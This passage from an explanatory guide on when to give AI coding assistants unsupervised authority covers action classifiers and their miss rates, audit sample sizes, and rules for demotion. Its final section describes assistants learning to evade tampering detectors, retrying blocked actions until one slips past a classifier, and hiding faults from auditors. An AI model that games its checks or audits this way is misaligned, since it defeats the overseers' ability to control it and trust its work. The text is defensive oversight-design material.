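The second stage makes the tool far less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant for everyday use but also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases and the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. These figures come from a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current rates may differ. An outside test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* found a higher miss rate of 81 per cent on 128 ambiguous requests.

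In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said or approved too broadly. Asking an assistant to clean up a pull request, for example, does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Many promotion rules make the same error on a larger scale by treating approval of one action as consent to another.

Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The stronger case for it is that few people review carefully all day, and in the test with planted dangerous commands, the automated check caught far more of them than people did.

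Cursor's check can also open files in the project, such as a script that a command would run. This gives it more information than the command alone, though the assistant may have written some of those files. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the check blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption. They don't give a miss rate, so these figures measure the check's convenience but not its safety.

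OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Vaughan (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, cites OpenAI's figures: the reviewer approves 99.1 per cent of the actions that reach it and, in tests, catches 90.3 per cent of overreaching ones.

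Vaughan (2026) reports in *RADAR at Meta* that Meta's automated system reviewed more than 535,000 finished code changes and merged over 331,000 of them, with one-fiftieth as many production incidents per change as human-reviewed code. But the system selects changes by risk, so people probably reviewed the harder ones, and the comparison does not show that the system reviews fifty times better than people do.

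| Rule | Evidence it uses | What withdraws authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | Users' approvals | A falling rate or an incident, if the team has specified one | A less careful user looks like a better assistant |
| Trust score | Labelled outcomes | A violation or anomaly, at once | The labels and weights decide the result |
| Permission prediction | The user's past choices | A change in the user's choices | It reproduces the user's mistakes |
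| Check of each action | The action and the user's request | Repeated blocks within a session | Some dangerous actions get through |

The per-action check seems the best default because it doesn't reward the assistant for a good approval record. But it only tests whether an action is authorised and safe, not whether the work is good. A library update can pass the check and still break the program. A team also needs evidence about results to decide whether an assistant can do a type of work unsupervised.

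### From 49 approvals to 299 audits

Suppose a team wants its coding assistant to update third-party libraries without asking, and the user has approved the last 49 updates without changes. If the team counts each approval as a success, the trust score is 50/51, just above the 0.98 threshold.

This is much weaker evidence than it appears, even if the user catches every fault. An assistant that gets 2 per cent of updates wrong has a 37 per cent chance of 49 clean updates in a row, and one that gets 5 per cent wrong has an 8 per cent chance. Under the same uniform prior, the probability that the error rate is below 1 per cent is only 39 per cent. A rule that promoted the assistant after any run of 49 clean updates would be weaker still, since an assistant with a 5 per cent error rate would reach such a run after about 227 updates on average.

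Now suppose the team will accept an error rate of up to 1 per cent and wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of passing n independent audits without an error. The team needs the smallest n for which this is no more than 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 audits

A stricter limit requires a much larger sample. Allowing one error also requires a larger sample, but it makes a good assistant less likely to fail through bad luck.

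| Error rate to rule out | Errors allowed | Audits needed | Chance that an assistant with a 0.1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 0 | 59 | 94% |
| 1% or more | 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1% or more | 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 0.1% or more | 0 | 2,995 | 5% |

The team has to sample from everything the assistant proposed, including what the user rejected. In the earlier example of 900 sound and 100 faulty proposals, a perfect judge approves only the sound ones. An audit of only the approved changes would find no errors, but without review the assistant would make 100 faulty changes per 1,000.

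The team should also choose the sample size before it starts auditing. If it keeps auditing batches of 299 until one has no errors, each batch gives an assistant with a 1 per cent error rate another one-in-twenty chance of passing.

The calculation assumes that auditors find every fault. If they find only 80 per cent of planted faults, the team needs 373 clean audits. Ordinary approvals are much weaker evidence. If users catch only 13.6 per cent of faults, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, 299 approvals in a row show only that the error rate is below about 7 per cent.

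### A rule for one class of actions

A workable rule can combine audits of results with an automated check of each action. The procedure below builds on the chapter on widening authority in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and adds parts of the systems described above.

1. Define one class of actions and what counts as a correct result. Restarting a service and changing a password need separate records, because hundreds of clean restarts say nothing about passwords. A restart is correct only if the service works afterwards, not merely if the command finished.
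2. Set a ceiling before looking at the record. Actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage always need a person's approval, however well the assistant performs. The ceiling can also cover combinations. AgentCap, for example, can forbid an agent to hold two permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.
3. Log every proposal, including those that users rejected or ignored, and record what they changed in those they edited.
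4. Audit a random sample of the size fixed in advance. The auditors should not be regular users of the assistant. They should see the change and the results of tests that the assistant did not write, but not its summary.
5. Check that the people who remain responsible can step in. Before showing them the answer, ask them to predict what an action will change and how they would undo it.
6. Promote the assistant by one step and set an expiry date. AgentCap's banking example takes expiry to an extreme, with a permission to send money that covers one transfer and lapses after 30 seconds. For library updates, 90 days might be reasonable, with renewal depending on new audits.
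7. Keep the automated check running on every action after promotion. Good audit results for library updates do not authorise an unusual command in the middle of one.
8. Start a new record when the model, its instructions or the software around it changes, because the old record describes a different system.

The team should also test the controls. Stephanie Jarmak, the handbook's author, built a queue that was supposed to hold certain actions until a person approved them. An audit found that some scripts went ahead anyway when a required component was missing. A team can look for such failures in an isolated copy of the system by rejecting an action, letting a request time out and switching off each component in turn. It should test demotion the same way, because a permission removed from the settings may stay active in a running session.

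### Taking authority back

While the assistant still asks for approval, a team can compare approvals with reverts. If the work is improving, approvals should rise and reverts should fall. If both rise, users are probably letting more faults through. The team should then stop any planned promotion and return the assistant to closer supervision in related classes of work. If reverts hold steady, the comparison is less informative, because users may have stopped checking.

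After promotion, the team has no more approvals to count in that class, so it needs to keep auditing. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 library updates a month and the team audits 50 at random. If a single error triggers demotion, the team has a 92 per cent chance of catching a rise in the error rate to 5 per cent within the month. But an assistant with an acceptable error rate of 0.5 per cent would also lose its authority in 22 per cent of months. If demotion requires two errors, the chance of catching the rise falls to 72 per cent and the chance of a false alarm falls to under 3 per cent.

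Two errors is a sensible threshold for demoting the assistant on library updates, which people can undo. One should be enough when mistakes are more harmful, and the team can investigate while the assistant goes back to asking for approval. Demotion should take effect immediately, even if the permission has not expired. Recovery should require a new audit sample, since a run of actions without a reported error adds little evidence if nobody examined them.

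A system can also withdraw authority within a session. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and ends the session if no user is present. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average, so an ordinary session is unlikely to reach the limit through false alarms alone.

None of this repairs past damage or restores the user's own habits and skills, so limits on irreversible actions and caps on reliance are still useful.

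### The price of the rule

At ten minutes each, 299 audits take about 50 hours for one class of actions. A large company can do this work once for many users. An individual, who would be doing it for only one, is probably better off with an automated check and a short list of permitted actions.

Narrow classes make the record more meaningful but slower to build. An assistant that makes 1,000 proposals spread evenly over five classes has 200 in each, so none of the classes can reach 299. A team that performs ten database migrations a month would need two and a half years to get there. The handbook accepts that an assistant can't earn authority from the local record over an action too rare for the evidence to accumulate, even if every attempt so far has gone well.

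Starting again with every new model is the most awkward requirement. Cursor can release a new version of Composer about every five hours, far faster than anyone can complete 50 hours of audits. A team could keep promoted work on a fixed version for a few months. It could also test each new version on cases the team has already audited, and have people audit only a smaller sample of new cases. Good results on the old cases mean less, however, if those cases have entered the training data.

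These drawbacks suggest reserving promotion for frequent, reversible actions, where evidence accumulates quickly and mistakes do little harm. People would still approve many of the most important actions, so the team would still need planted tests to see how well they review them.

### Gaming the audits and the checks

An assistant can learn to pass audits and classifiers, just as it can learn to win user acceptance, if their results are used in training. In a simulation by Uesato and colleagues, an agent trained with a tampering detector learned to evade it. Selection can have the same effect if a company keeps whichever version its classifier blocks least often.

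An assistant may also get past a check by trying again. When Cursor's or Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the assistant receives an explanation and can try another way, which usually helps because it may find a safer method. But if a classifier misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks an action once will often block it again. Gomes and McPeak still looked for cases where repeated runs gave different answers, and adjusted the check to make it more consistent. OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer and stops the agent after repeated denials.

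Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval can also make faults harder for human auditors to find. Auditors can therefore find no faults in a sample even when the work is no better.

Several precautions make gaming less likely:

- Keep audit results and classifier decisions out of the training reward, and do not use them to choose between versions.
- Select actions for audit at random after the assistant has finished, so that it cannot treat audited work differently.
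- Plant faults among the audited cases to measure how many the auditors catch, and update the faults as the assistant's mistakes change.
- Use a different model for the automated check where possible, because two copies of the same model may share blind spots.

The first precaution is hard to maintain. If audits reveal a fault, the developers will want to fix it, and the next version will then do better on that kind of audit, but the improvement may not carry over to other work. The team can use the old cases to improve the assistant, but it needs new ones to decide on the next promotion.
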